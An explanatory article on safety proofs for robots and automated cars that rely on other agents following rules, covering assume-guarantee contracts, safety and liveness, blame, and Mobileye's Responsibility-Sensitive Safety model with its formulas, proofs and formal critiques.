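# Safety guarantees that depend on other agents following rules: assume-guarantee contracts, responsibility and blame

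## What it means for a safety guarantee to depend on others

People who build robots, automated cars and other machines that share a space often want a proof that their machine will never take part in a certain kind of accident. Many such proofs hold only if everyone else in the space follows certain rules. For example, suppose two robots enter a corridor from opposite ends, and the corridor is just wide enough for them to pass. If each keeps to its own right-hand side, they pass without touching. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, used robots that keep right along marked paths to argue for "social laws", which each programmer obeys and may assume that all the others obey too. With such laws, the robots don't need a central controller and don't have to negotiate each time they meet. The paper's traffic laws exclude collisions "provided that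 all programmers abide by the law".

Without the condition, one robot can do little by itself to avoid a crash. If the first robot keeps right and the second keeps to its own left, they are on the same side of the corridor and meet head-on. The first robot could switch sides, but the second may switch at the same moment, as people do in a hallway. If R means "keep right" and L means "keep left", the pairs (R, R) and (L, L) are safe and the pairs (R, L) and (L, R) end in a crash, so neither R nor L is safe regardless of what the other robot does. Tennenholtz (1998) describes a convention as a social law that picks out one combination of actions for everyone. A rule for the corridor only needs to do that, and it could pick either (R, R) or (L, L) as long as both robots follow it.

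A robot that cannot count on the other can still stop, but the other robot can drive into it while it is stationary. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a test in which a robot met a person in a corridor wide enough for only one of them. The person never stopped walking, as might happen with someone looking at a phone. The robot slowed down, tried to back away, then stopped, and every run of the test ended in a collision. If both parties stop, they avoid a collision but neither gets through. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that two robots with collision-avoidance controllers can end up this way, both standing still once the gap between them has shrunk to the safety margin. Shoham and Tennenholtz rejected a ban on all motion because it would have kept their robots from reaching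 their destinations.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. In their example, a car on a motorway is surrounded by other cars, and nothing it does, even stopping, can prevent one of them from crashing into it. They write that a car could rule out ever being in that position only by staying in the parking lot.

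Whether stopping is cautious depends on the rules in force. Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law is for robots without sensors on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. Every robot must keep moving, one square at a time, along a single loop that visits the whole grid. The law guarantees that no robots collide and that each reaches its destination in a number of steps that grows with *n*². A robot that stopped would break the law, and the robot behind, unable to see it, would run into it.

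### Executions, safety and liveness

An agent is anything that observes and acts in a shared environment, such as a driver, a robot, or a program. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each state of the environment, and it may involve chance, as in "keep right with probability 0.95". A joint action, such as (R, L), consists of the actions that all agents take at one step. The state and joint action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. An execution is the resulting sequence of alternating states and joint actions. A trace records the facts about each state in an execution that are relevant to the requirement, such as "the robots are touching" or "robot 1 has left the corridor".

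*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses strict definitions of this sort. A group's policies satisfy a safety requirement only if every execution they can produce satisfies it. Policies with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a collision therefore fail a requirement to avoid collisions.

Computer scientists divide requirements into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness its formal definition and also defined safety. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property *P* as a set of such sequences.

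- *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever has happened in it, has at least one continuation that lies in *P*.

"The robots never collide" is a safety property, because a collision happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. "Each robot eventually leaves at the far end" is a liveness property. Even after watching the two robots stand still for an hour, an observer cannot say it has been violated, since they might move in the next minute. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The requirement that the robots pass each other in the corridor, for example, combines not colliding with getting through. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock as a safety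 property, because they treat deadlock as the bad thing that must never happen. The word "safe" is therefore clear only when the bad thing is specified, since two permanently stuck robots violate freedom from deadlock but satisfy freedom from collisions.

A safety violation happens at an identifiable moment, so an investigator can ask what each agent had done up to that point and which agents had already broken a rule.

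### Assumptions about physics and about conduct

A guarantee that depends on others has the form "if *A* holds, then *G* holds". Adalat and colleagues write it as ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩, meaning that the component *C* guarantees *G* under the assumption *A*. Together, *A* and *G* form a contract. For a robot in the corridor, *A* is that the oncoming robot keeps right and *G* is that there is no head-on collision. If *A* turns out false, the statement remains true, but nobody can infer from it whether the robots will collide.

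Designers can assume less about other agents if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explores this tradeoff systematically with machine-checked proofs. If obstacles never move, it proves that the robot never collides with one. If obstacles may move in any way up to a known top speed *V*, it proves only passive safety, meaning that the robot never collides while it is moving, though something may still hit it once it has stopped.

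Their condition for passive safety also shows where the assumptions enter. Before it accelerates, a robot moving at speed *v* must have more than this distance to the nearest obstacle:

*v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

Here *b* is the robot's braking power, *A* (in this formula only) its maximum acceleration, and *ε* the longest time between two of its control decisions. The first term is the robot's own braking distance, the second is how far an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes, and the last covers the delay before the robot can react. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, can brake and accelerate at 1 m/s², and makes a control decision every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.71 metres if obstacles stand still and 1.91 metres if they may move at 1 m/s.

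The values of *b*, *A* and *ε* describe the robot's hardware and software, so a claim about them is an assumption about physics in a broad sense. *V* is also a physical assumption if it is the highest speed that any motor in the building can produce. If it is the posted speed limit, it is an assumption about conduct, and it holds only as long as the others obey the limit. The inequality looks the same in both cases. Physical assumptions can fail too, for example when brakes wear out or floors get wet. But if another agent learns to behave differently, that can make an assumption about conduct false, while it cannot lengthen this robot's braking distance.

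A safety guarantee for a car in traffic cannot practically rely on physics alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a safe-driving model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in which a car assumes that the car in front will not brake harder than a set value, even though it may well be able to. If the car in front brakes harder than that, the safety proof no longer holds and an accident may follow. A designer can raise the value to cover more cases, but this increases following distances. At the limit, every car would have to treat the car ahead as if it were already standing still, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic. The dispute is therefore over how much a proof should assume about other drivers' conduct and who should vouch for those assumptions.

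### Agents that learn at the same time

Many agents now learn their policies by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions which brought more reward than expected become more likely. Over many repetitions, this can produce skilled behaviour that no programmer wrote down. The standard theory covers a single learner in an environment whose workings do not change. It still applies when other agents are present if their policies stay fixed, as with a robot that always keeps right. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the learner can then treat the other agents as part of the environment. If the others also learn, each learner's environment changes whenever the others adjust their policies. The technical term for such an environment is non-stationary,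 and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) records an older name, the moving target problem.

Suppose a robot at the mouth of the corridor can wait, for a reward of 0, or go in on the right, for a reward of 1 if it gets through and −9 if it crashes. Let *q* be the probability that the oncoming robot keeps right. The average reward for going in is then 10*q* − 9, which beats waiting only if *q* is above 0.9. At *q* = 0.95 the average is 0.5, and the robot learns to go in. If the other robot's learning then lowers *q* to 0.85, the average falls to −0.5 and waiting becomes the better choice, even though the corridor, the rewards and the first robot's policy have not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can shift while the world and its own policy stay the same, and that the usual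 convergence proofs for a single learner no longer apply.

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, derive the same kind of threshold for the Stag Hunt, a two-player game in which cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates, and a cautious alternative gives a middling payoff whatever the partner does. Cooperation is worth it when the partner's probability of cooperating is at least (*r*ₕ − *r*ₛ)/(*r*꜀ − *r*ₛ), where *r*ₕ is the cautious payoff, *r*ₛ the payoff for cooperating alone and *r*꜀ the payoff for cooperating together. Close to the threshold the two options are worth nearly the same, so a learner gets hardly any signal about which is better and is most sensitive to chance variation in what the partner does. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes changes in other agents' behaviour to their structured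 learning, which may be a response to the agent that is trying to predict them, so that agent can't simply average the changes out as noise.

A safety proof still holds when another robot changes its behaviour, as long as the robot keeps satisfying the proof's assumptions. If the proof assumes only that the robot keeps right, the robot can learn to move faster or take a different route without affecting the proof. The models of Mitsch and colleagues go further and allow an obstacle to move in any continuous way below the speed limit, regardless of how it came to move that way. The proof may no longer hold if the robot's reward favours behaviour that the assumption excludes, such as cutting across to the left to save a few seconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no mechanism to make a policy satisfy the assumptions of another agent's proof. Penalties in the reward discourage violations,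 but Adalat and colleagues note that penalties are not enough to verify that a deployed policy is safe.

### Three senses of responsibility

When an assumption about conduct fails, people ask who was responsible, but "responsibility" can mean three different things. The driving model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contains an example of each. The first is a duty held in advance. They write that the rear car is responsible for keeping a safe distance from the car in front, and this applies whether or not an accident ever happens. The second is a responsibility share, meaning each car's part of the effort needed to avoid a collision. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both should brake under the model, but the one going against the lane's direction should brake harder, though they do not call this responsibility. The third is blame, which is assigned afterwards. If a car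 fails to respond properly to a dangerous situation, they call it responsible for the accident that follows.

A robot's share of the work of keeping a safe distance can differ from its share of the blame when that distance is not kept. Suppose the two robots in the corridor need another 40 centimetres between them, and their rule requires the first to move 30 and the second to move 10. If the second moves its 10 centimetres and the first does not move, the second bears none of the blame for the missing 30, even though it was assigned the smaller share of the work.

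Confusing them can also make a guarantee sound stronger than it is. Mitsch and colleagues say that, intuitively, their robot is safe if it can never be to blame for a collision. That is reasonable to prove about a robot that does not control the agents around it, but a person who walks into the stopped robot may still get hurt. What the guarantee covers then depends on how blame is assigned. The hospital study calls its corridor collision the human's fault and therefore not critical. Yet in one resolution the study describes, the robot leaves the corridor and waits at the side until the person has crossed. Anyone who considers that the robot's duty would judge the collision differently.

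### What a proof may assume

Safety proofs make four main kinds of assumption about how other agents will behave. RSS relies on a fixed rule for every road user, with numerical limits that regulators are meant to set. Adalat and colleagues rely on a certified contract. Each agent can count on the others' obligations because a computation has checked the whole set together, and shields, components that block unsafe actions, enforce them. In a third approach, each agent's share of the effort is learned or negotiated, as when two robots on a collision course agree that each will move slightly to its right. Mitsch and colleagues' proof of passive safety assumes almost nothing about others beyond a top speed, and it guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before anything hits it.

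## Fixed rules of conduct: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. Absolute safety is impossible on a busy road, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from what society already expects of human drivers. Under tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, people whose actions could harm others owe them a duty of reasonable care. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, and their answers change over time. A driver who prepared for the worst that every other road user could do would never get anywhere. Drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave, and RSS expresses these assumptions as formulas.

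Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the formulas to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. Sound formulas agree with how people understand the duty of care, and there would be no accidents if everyone followed them. Useful formulas let a car make progress in traffic. If "careful" meant never affecting anybody else, for example, a car could change lanes only if it found a gap so large that no other driver had to adjust, and it would hold up everyone behind it while it waited. Formulas are efficiently verifiable if engineers can prove that a car obeys them. The proof is difficult if an action that looks harmless now can lead, much later, to an accident that is the car's own fault.

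The model makes five common-sense rules precise:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut into another lane recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken, so a driver with priority must still try not to hit someone who fails to yield.
4. Take care in places where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid an accident and would not cause another by doing so, you must avoid it.

### The safe following distance

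Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and neither ever reverses. To find out how much room the rear car needs, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the worst case that the model allows. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rear car has to expect. The rear car takes some time to respond and happens to be speeding up during that time. It then brakes, though only at the minimum rate that the model requires, until it stops. The smallest distance at which the cars still do not touch is

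*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time. The minimum braking of the rear car is *b*, and *B* is the hardest braking that it has to expect from the front car. Each term is a stretch of road:

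- *vρ* is how far the rear car travels during its response time at the speed it already has.
- *aρ*²/2 is the extra distance it covers by accelerating during that time.
- (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, *v* + *aρ*.
- *u*²/2*B* is the braking distance of the front car. The formula subtracts it because the front car also moves forward before it stops, which leaves the rear car that much more room.

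For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration limit of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and assumed maximum braking of 8 m/s². The rear car needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres to stop and the front car needs 25 metres, so the safe distance between them at the start is 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

At this speed, 56.5 metres is about 2.8 seconds of travel. Mobileye compares its first rule to the "two-second rule" taught to learner drivers, which would give 40 metres. The safe distance depends heavily on the response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model for logicians and computer scientists, lists the same sample values except for a response time of 0.3 seconds. With that response time, the safe distance falls to 34.1 metres, or 1.7 seconds of travel.

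The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must also show that they don't touch earlier. If the cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end. Hasuo points out that this step needs *b* to be smaller than *B*. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, they might come closest while both were still moving, and the formula could miss a collision.

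### Dangerous situations and proper responses

The rule for following another car lets the rear car drive freely while the distance between the two cars is safe. When the distance becomes too short, the situation becomes dangerous, and this moment is called the danger threshold time. From then on, both cars must make a proper response. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than *B*. This limit is an assumption for the rear car and an obligation for the front car, as in an assume-guarantee contract.

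When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, neither is the front or rear car, so the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances, and both cars must brake. Suppose each travels at 10 m/s, with a response time of 1 second and an acceleration limit of 2 m/s². Each can reach 12 m/s and cover 11 metres before it brakes. If the car in its proper lane must then brake at 3 m/s² and the wrong-way car at 4 m/s², they need another 24 and 18 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 64 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a car that reverses quickly into a parking space in the same way, so the driver behind it is not automatically at fault for hitting it.

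Cars also have to keep apart sideways. No moving car holds a perfectly straight line, so the model disregards sideways wobble within a small margin, *μ*. The sideways distance between two cars is safe if they could both accelerate towards each other at the maximum sideways rate for the response time, then brake sideways at the minimum rate, and still end up at least *μ* apart. For example, two cars are side by side and not drifting, with a response time of 1 second, a sideways acceleration limit of 0.2 m/s², minimum sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres. Each could move 12.5 centimetres sideways before it stopped drifting, so they need 35 centimetres between them.

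Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS therefore counts a situation as dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, and whichever became unsafe last determines the proper response. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s in neighbouring lanes, one of them 10 metres ahead. This is less than the safe following distance of 56.5 metres, but the situation is not dangerous while both stay in their lanes. If the car ahead starts to move across, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways. The car behind is not drifting, so it only has to stay in its lane. If the other car keeps coming, rule 5 requires the car behind to brake or swerve where it safely can. If the car ahead had been 60 metres in front, it could have changed lanes without creating any danger, because the lengthwise distance would have been safe. This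 makes rule 2 precise by defining a cut-in as reckless if it leaves the car behind less than the safe following distance.

### Why there are no collisions if everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove in their Lemma 5 that if all cars on a multi-lane road respond properly at all times, none of them ever collide. The proof takes any two cars and follows them through time:

1. Before either car starts to drive, they have not collided, and the first one may set off only if the situation is not dangerous.
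2. While the situation is not dangerous, they cannot collide, because they would first have to come within an unsafe distance of each other in both directions.
3. If the situation becomes dangerous, there was a safe distance in at least one direction just before. By definition, that distance is long enough for both cars to carry out their proper responses without touching.
4. The responses continue until the distance is safe again or the cars are no longer approaching each other in one of the two directions. If the situation later stops being dangerous, the argument returns to step 2. If it never does, the cars still do not collide.

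This is a proof by induction. It shows that if there has been no collision up to one moment when the situation is not dangerous, there will have been none by the next such moment, and so on for the whole journey. It also addresses the concern that a harmless action may have late consequences, because engineers only have to check that the car keeps to its response whenever it is in danger now, without predicting where a lane change will have led in ten minutes' time.

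The proof deals with two cars at a time, but a car in traffic must be able to respond properly to all its neighbours at once. Cars ahead can only limit how much it accelerates or require it to brake. If one permits an acceleration of 2 m/s² and another requires braking at 4 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. Cars behind only require it not to brake harder than *B*. Since *b* is smaller than *B*, the car can always brake hard enough for the traffic in front and gently enough for the traffic behind.

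A small change to the rules could invalidate the proof by pairs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine adding a rule requiring the front car to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. A car with a fast driver behind it and a braking car ahead would then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. To settle such conflicts, it would have to consider all the vehicles together instead of in pairs, which takes much more computation. They call their method a star-shape calculation because a car only has to consider the lines from itself to each of its neighbours.

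### Junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users

Where roads cross or merge, "ahead" and "sideways" depend on whose road one measures along. From the point of view of a car on a main road, a car that approaches a stop sign on a side road is moving sideways at great speed. If the ordinary sideways rule applied, the main-road car would have to slow down for it every time. RSS therefore describes each car relative to its own route and gives some routes priority over others. The distance between two cars whose routes meet is safe in any of three cases:

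- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other car's route, even if it accelerates during its response time.
- One car is ahead of the other, and if it brakes hard, the other can stop behind it.
- The two cars cannot be at the same point of the junction at the same time, whatever they do within the model's limits on acceleration and braking.

If the distance then becomes unsafe, the proper response depends on why it was safe before. If the car without priority could have stopped, it must stop, and the other car may drive normally. If one car was ahead, the car behind must brake. If timing alone kept them apart, both must brake.

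Because one car can count as being ahead of the other, a driver on a side road can join heavy traffic on a main road if the oncoming car has room to stop. The same idea also explains rule 3. A car gains priority over the cross traffic when its light turns green, but it must still stop for a car stuck in the middle of the junction if it has enough distance to do so.

The same scheme applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. For a person standing still in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of half a second and an acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². Such a person could move 50 centimetres in any direction before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. A pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing does not have priority, and a car may assume they will stay on the pavement. If they step out anyway, the car must brake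 if it is still far enough away.

Rule 4 requires further assumptions, because a car cannot respond to something that its sensors cannot detect. A fully cautious driver would have to imagine a car behind every building, approaching at any speed, and could never turn onto a main road. RSS lets drivers assume that hidden road users keep within certain speed limits for that place, and that drivers ahead are responding properly to whatever is in front of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the need for the second assumption with a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s². It needs 45 metres to stop, so without the assumption it would have to stay at least 45 metres behind the car ahead in case a stationary vehicle was hidden just in front of that car. People on motorways often leave much less room.

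Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, it can be proved that nobody collides if everyone follows the rules, even when some road users are hidden from others. If a third car blocks the view between two others, it must respond properly to both, so the two hidden cars cannot get into a situation they had no reason to expect. The proof depends on the third car complying. If it rushes up to a stationary vehicle and swerves aside at the last moment, the car behind it may hit the stationary vehicle despite following every rule.

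### The assumptions and the word "cause"

RSS gives a narrower guarantee when only one car complies than when every car on the road does. A rear car that always responds properly will not hit the car in front as long as that car neither reverses nor brakes harder than *B*. In the example above, a front car that braked at 10 m/s² would stop in 20 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case the rear car would have 5 metres too little room to stop.

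The rear car cannot measure *B* because it has no way to find out how good the front car's brakes are. If it assumed no limit on the front car's braking, the safe distance in the example would grow from 56.5 to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these determine what every driver, human or automated, may assume about the others. The values can differ between drivers, since an automated car usually responds faster than a person and can brake more effectively, and everyone needs different values on wet or icy roads. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023), a company article, compares the choice to setting speed limits. One country might require longer distances for safety, and another might prefer cars that blend into its traffic.

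Mobileye has described the resulting guarantee to the public in different ways. In October 2017, Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* printed Mobileye's definition of a "safe state" for an autonomous vehicle (AV), in which "there is no risk that the AV will cause an accident", even if other vehicles act recklessly. Dagan (2019), a Mobileye executive, wrote in *Digitizing the Social Contract for Safer Roads* that a vehicle's decisions will not cause an accident if all agents implement RSS and the vehicle's other systems work properly. The company's 2023 article omits the condition about other agents and states that an AV that follows the five rules "will never cause an accident".

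The unconditional versions are wrong by Mobileye's own account if "cause an accident" means "be in a collision that a more careful car would have avoided". A car that follows at exactly the safe distance can run into a car that brakes harder than *B*, and a longer gap would have prevented the collision. The statements are true by definition if the phrase means "fail to respond properly". Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, list as a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be held responsible for an accident, and add that this should be obvious from the definition of responsibility. Lemma 5 is a stronger kind of result because it is about cars physically touching, but it applies only if everyone complies. Neither result indicates how often an RSS car will crash among drivers who do not follow the model.

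### How Mobileye has used the model

Dagan also presented RSS as a way to improve human driving. He argued that traffic law leaves gaps, for example at roundabouts and dashed lane lines, where road users have to negotiate. An informal social contract fills these gaps, but it is vague and almost impossible to enforce. RSS was meant to be a digital version of that contract, precise enough for a computer to apply and for an investigator to check after an accident. Mobileye had designed a driver-assistance system based on RSS. It would use cameras around the car and make small preventive corrections so that the driver would not need emergency braking.

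Mobileye wrote in February 2023 that RSS forms the basis of its self-driving cars' driving policy, the software that decides what the car does next. The cars continually calculate reasonable worst cases, rather than every possible future, on Mobileye's EyeQ chips. The company also invited outsiders to look for situations that a car under RSS could not handle.

In August 2026 Mobileye still presented the model on its website, with the formulas for following and sideways distance, and listed a China ITS Industry Alliance standard that takes its minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS. The most recent dated item on the page is from March 2020, so it is weak evidence about the software in Mobileye's current cars. The 2023 statement is better evidence of use, but it comes from the company and includes no crash or test data.

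### Formal versions of RSS

Logicians and computer scientists have since tried to restate RSS precisely enough for a computer to check it. Roohi and colleagues did this for cars on a straight road and found that the response time in the original covers only the time a car needs to act. The original assumes that the car knows everyone's current position and speed without delay, but real sensors and computers take time. In Roohi and colleagues' model, each car sees the others as they were up to *ρ* seconds ago.

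Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars acting on delayed information can crash even if all of them follow the rules. In the 56.5-metre example, if the front car brakes just as the gap reaches 56.5 metres and the rear car's information is half a second old, the rear car travels another 10 metres at 20 m/s before its response time begins. It would therefore have needed a gap of 66.5 metres. Counting the delay as part of the response time would not solve the problem, because the car would still calculate its safe distance from outdated speeds. Roohi and colleagues write that they do not know how best to repair the definition, and that any repair would need its own proof.

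They also object to parts of the proper response. As they read the 2017 text, a rear car that has come to a full stop may never move forward again, and a front car that has stopped and set off again may never slow down. In a later revision of the paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a stopped rear car to set off whenever the situation is not dangerous.

Roohi and colleagues wrote definitions precise enough for PVS or Lean, programs that check mathematical proofs, but they left the main questions as challenges for others and did not produce a proof. Two of these challenges concern liveness, because a good model also needs a proof that cars can follow its rules and still travel. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cars can do this under RSS, but Lemma 5 proves only safety. Roohi and colleagues also examined nine automatic verification tools and found that none could express the problems.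 For example, none could represent delays.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated rules 1 to 3 into a deontic logic, which is a logic for reasoning about what agents ought to do and may do, without using speeds or distances. They left out rules 4 and 5, which they considered too vague. In this logic, an agent compares its available actions by how good the resulting futures are, whatever the other agents do. It ought to bring about any outcome that all of its best actions guarantee.

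Rule 3 was the hardest to translate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote that a car must not proceed unless everyone else has given it the right of way. If a car skids on a wet road and cannot help going forward, it can satisfy this rule only if everyone else gives way. The logic therefore implies that the car ought to make them give way, which it has no power to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced this with a weaker rule that a car that has not received the right of way does not go. But this rule would be satisfied even if nobody ever received the right of way and traffic stood still, so they also obliged the drivers as a group to give it to somebody, which no single car can do alone.

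They mainly criticise the star-shape calculation, in which a car considers only possible collisions between itself and each neighbour. A driver who keeps tapping the brakes may lead the car behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. In their logic, an agent counts as bringing about an accident if it helps to cause it and could have refrained. They conclude that RSS permits automated cars to facilitate accidents between others.

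This conclusion goes further than the text it is based on. The cited remarks explain why a car can calculate its responses one neighbour at a time, and do not discuss whether it may provoke accidents. If the first driver never brakes harder than *B*, Lemma 5 also implies that a crash further back can happen only if another driver did not respond properly. A logic without speeds and distances cannot take that into account. The criticism does hold to the extent that some drivers on real roads follow too closely, and RSS does not require a car to brake more smoothly to keep two cars behind it from hitting each other.

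Hasuo brings the model closest to the form "if *A* holds, then *G* holds". He splits RSS into rules, one for each kind of traffic situation. Each rule has a condition that a car can check from present positions and speeds, such as the following-distance formula, and a proper response. The response must prevent a collision if the car begins it while the condition is true. Hasuo proves this for one car following another, using the same steps as the original proof. He then shows that a whole journey is free of collisions if, at every moment, either some rule's condition is true or the car is carrying out a response that it began in time.

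To apply this result to a real car, engineers would need a rule for every kind of situation, each with its own proof. They would also have to show that the car's driving software obeys the rules, which is hard because the software contains machine-learned parts. To get around both problems, Hasuo recommends letting the complex software drive most of the time while a simple monitor checks the conditions. When a condition is about to fail, the monitor hands control to a second, simpler program that carries out the proper response. Engineers then only need to prove properties of the monitor and the simpler program. If no rule covers a situation, the complex software drives without a guarantee.

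In Hasuo's account, each car assumes that the others act responsibly, and must act responsibly itself so that they can assume the same of it. He therefore asks for two proofs for every rule, one that the response avoids collisions and one that it respects the five common-sense principles. The second proof cannot be fully rigorous, because the principles are informal. For a car that follows another, he argues that avoiding collisions satisfies principles 1 and 5 and that the others do not apply. Even the collision proofs had been done only on paper when he wrote in 2022, and he warned that people could easily make mistakes in them for more complicated traffic situations.

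## Assume-guarantee reasoning: proving the whole from its parts

The RSS proof lets each car rely on limits that the other cars must obey. Computer scientists have used proofs of this kind since the early 1980s to verify programs whose parts run at the same time. In 1981 Misra and Chandy published a method for programs whose parts send each other messages. In 1983 Jones published one for programs whose parts share memory, where one part can change a value while another is using it. With either method, a designer states what each part assumes about the others, proves the part correct under that assumption, and shows that the other parts make the assumption true. Logicians call this last step discharging the assumption.

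*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) explains that designers have to state assumptions because no system works as intended if its environment is hostile enough. The environment is everything the system interacts with that its builder does not control. *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* distinguishes two situations. A designer who splits one system into parts knows the environment of each part, because it consists of the other parts. A designer who builds a part for systems that don't exist yet has to write the assumption down, so that whoever combines the parts later can check it. Makers of cars and robots that will meet on a road or in a corridor are mostly in the second situation.

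### The chain rule

Triples of the form ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩ ("under *A*, *C* guarantees *G*") combine if one component guarantees exactly what another assumes:

from ⟨*A*⟩ *C*₁ ⟨*B*⟩ and ⟨*B*⟩ *C*₂ ⟨*G*⟩, infer ⟨*A*⟩ *C*₁ ∥ *C*₂ ⟨*G*⟩

Here *C*₁ ∥ *C*₂ stands for the two components running together.

For example, a warehouse might have a motorised trolley and a robot of the kind that Mitsch and colleagues verified. The trolley never exceeds 1 m/s, provided that no slope in the building is steeper than 3%. The robot never collides while it is moving, provided that nothing around it exceeds 1 m/s. If nothing else in the warehouse moves, then the robot never collides while it is moving, provided that no slope is steeper than 3%. This combined guarantee doesn't need to assume the speed limit, because the trolley's guarantee establishes it. The engineers who verified the robot did not need to see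 the trolley's program, and the trolley's makers can change its motor without affecting the robot's proof, as long as the trolley's triple stays true.

This also saves computation. If each machine has 1,000 internal states, two machines together have a million and ten have 10³⁰, far too many for a computer to check one by one. With the chain rule, a computer can check each machine separately, together with a short description of its assumptions. But somebody has to find the intermediate property *B*. The second proof fails if *B* is too weak, and the first fails if it is too strong. Lamport is sceptical in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, which discusses when a theorem for splitting up proofs is worth the effort.

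### When each component relies on the other

The trolley's proof does not depend on the robot, so the reasoning runs in one direction. Two robots in a corridor, or two cars under RSS, each rely on the other. *A Logical View of Composition* gives a simple rule for such cases. Let *M*₁ be the property that the first process should have and *M*₂ the property that the second should have:

If the first process satisfies "*M*₂ implies *M*₁" and the second satisfies "*M*₁ implies *M*₂", then *M*₁ and *M*₂ both hold when the processes run together.

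The paper points out that this rule is circular and, in general, wrong. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway, and each should eventually go through. Each is programmed to wait until the other has gone through, and then go. The first robot satisfies "if the second eventually goes, so does the first", and the second satisfies the reverse. When they meet, both wait forever. An implication is false only if its first half is true and its second half is false, so two implications in a circle are true when both properties hold and also when neither does. The rule is wrong because its premises don't exclude the second case.

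For safety properties, designers can rule it out, because any violation has to happen at a definite step. In the corridor, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are that the first and second robot never leave their own right-hand sides. The makers of each robot ensure that it keeps right at the next step if the other has kept right at every step so far. An induction then shows that both keep right for ever:

1. At step 0, both robots are on the right.
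2. If both have kept right up to step *n*, the first robot's obligation requires it to keep right at step *n* + 1, and the second robot's obligation requires the same of the second.
3. Both are therefore still on the right at step *n* + 1, and the argument repeats from there.

Neither robot can be the first to break the rule, and they cannot both break it for the first time at the same step. The same induction does not help at the doorway, because "eventually go through" is a liveness property and does not require a robot to move at any particular step.

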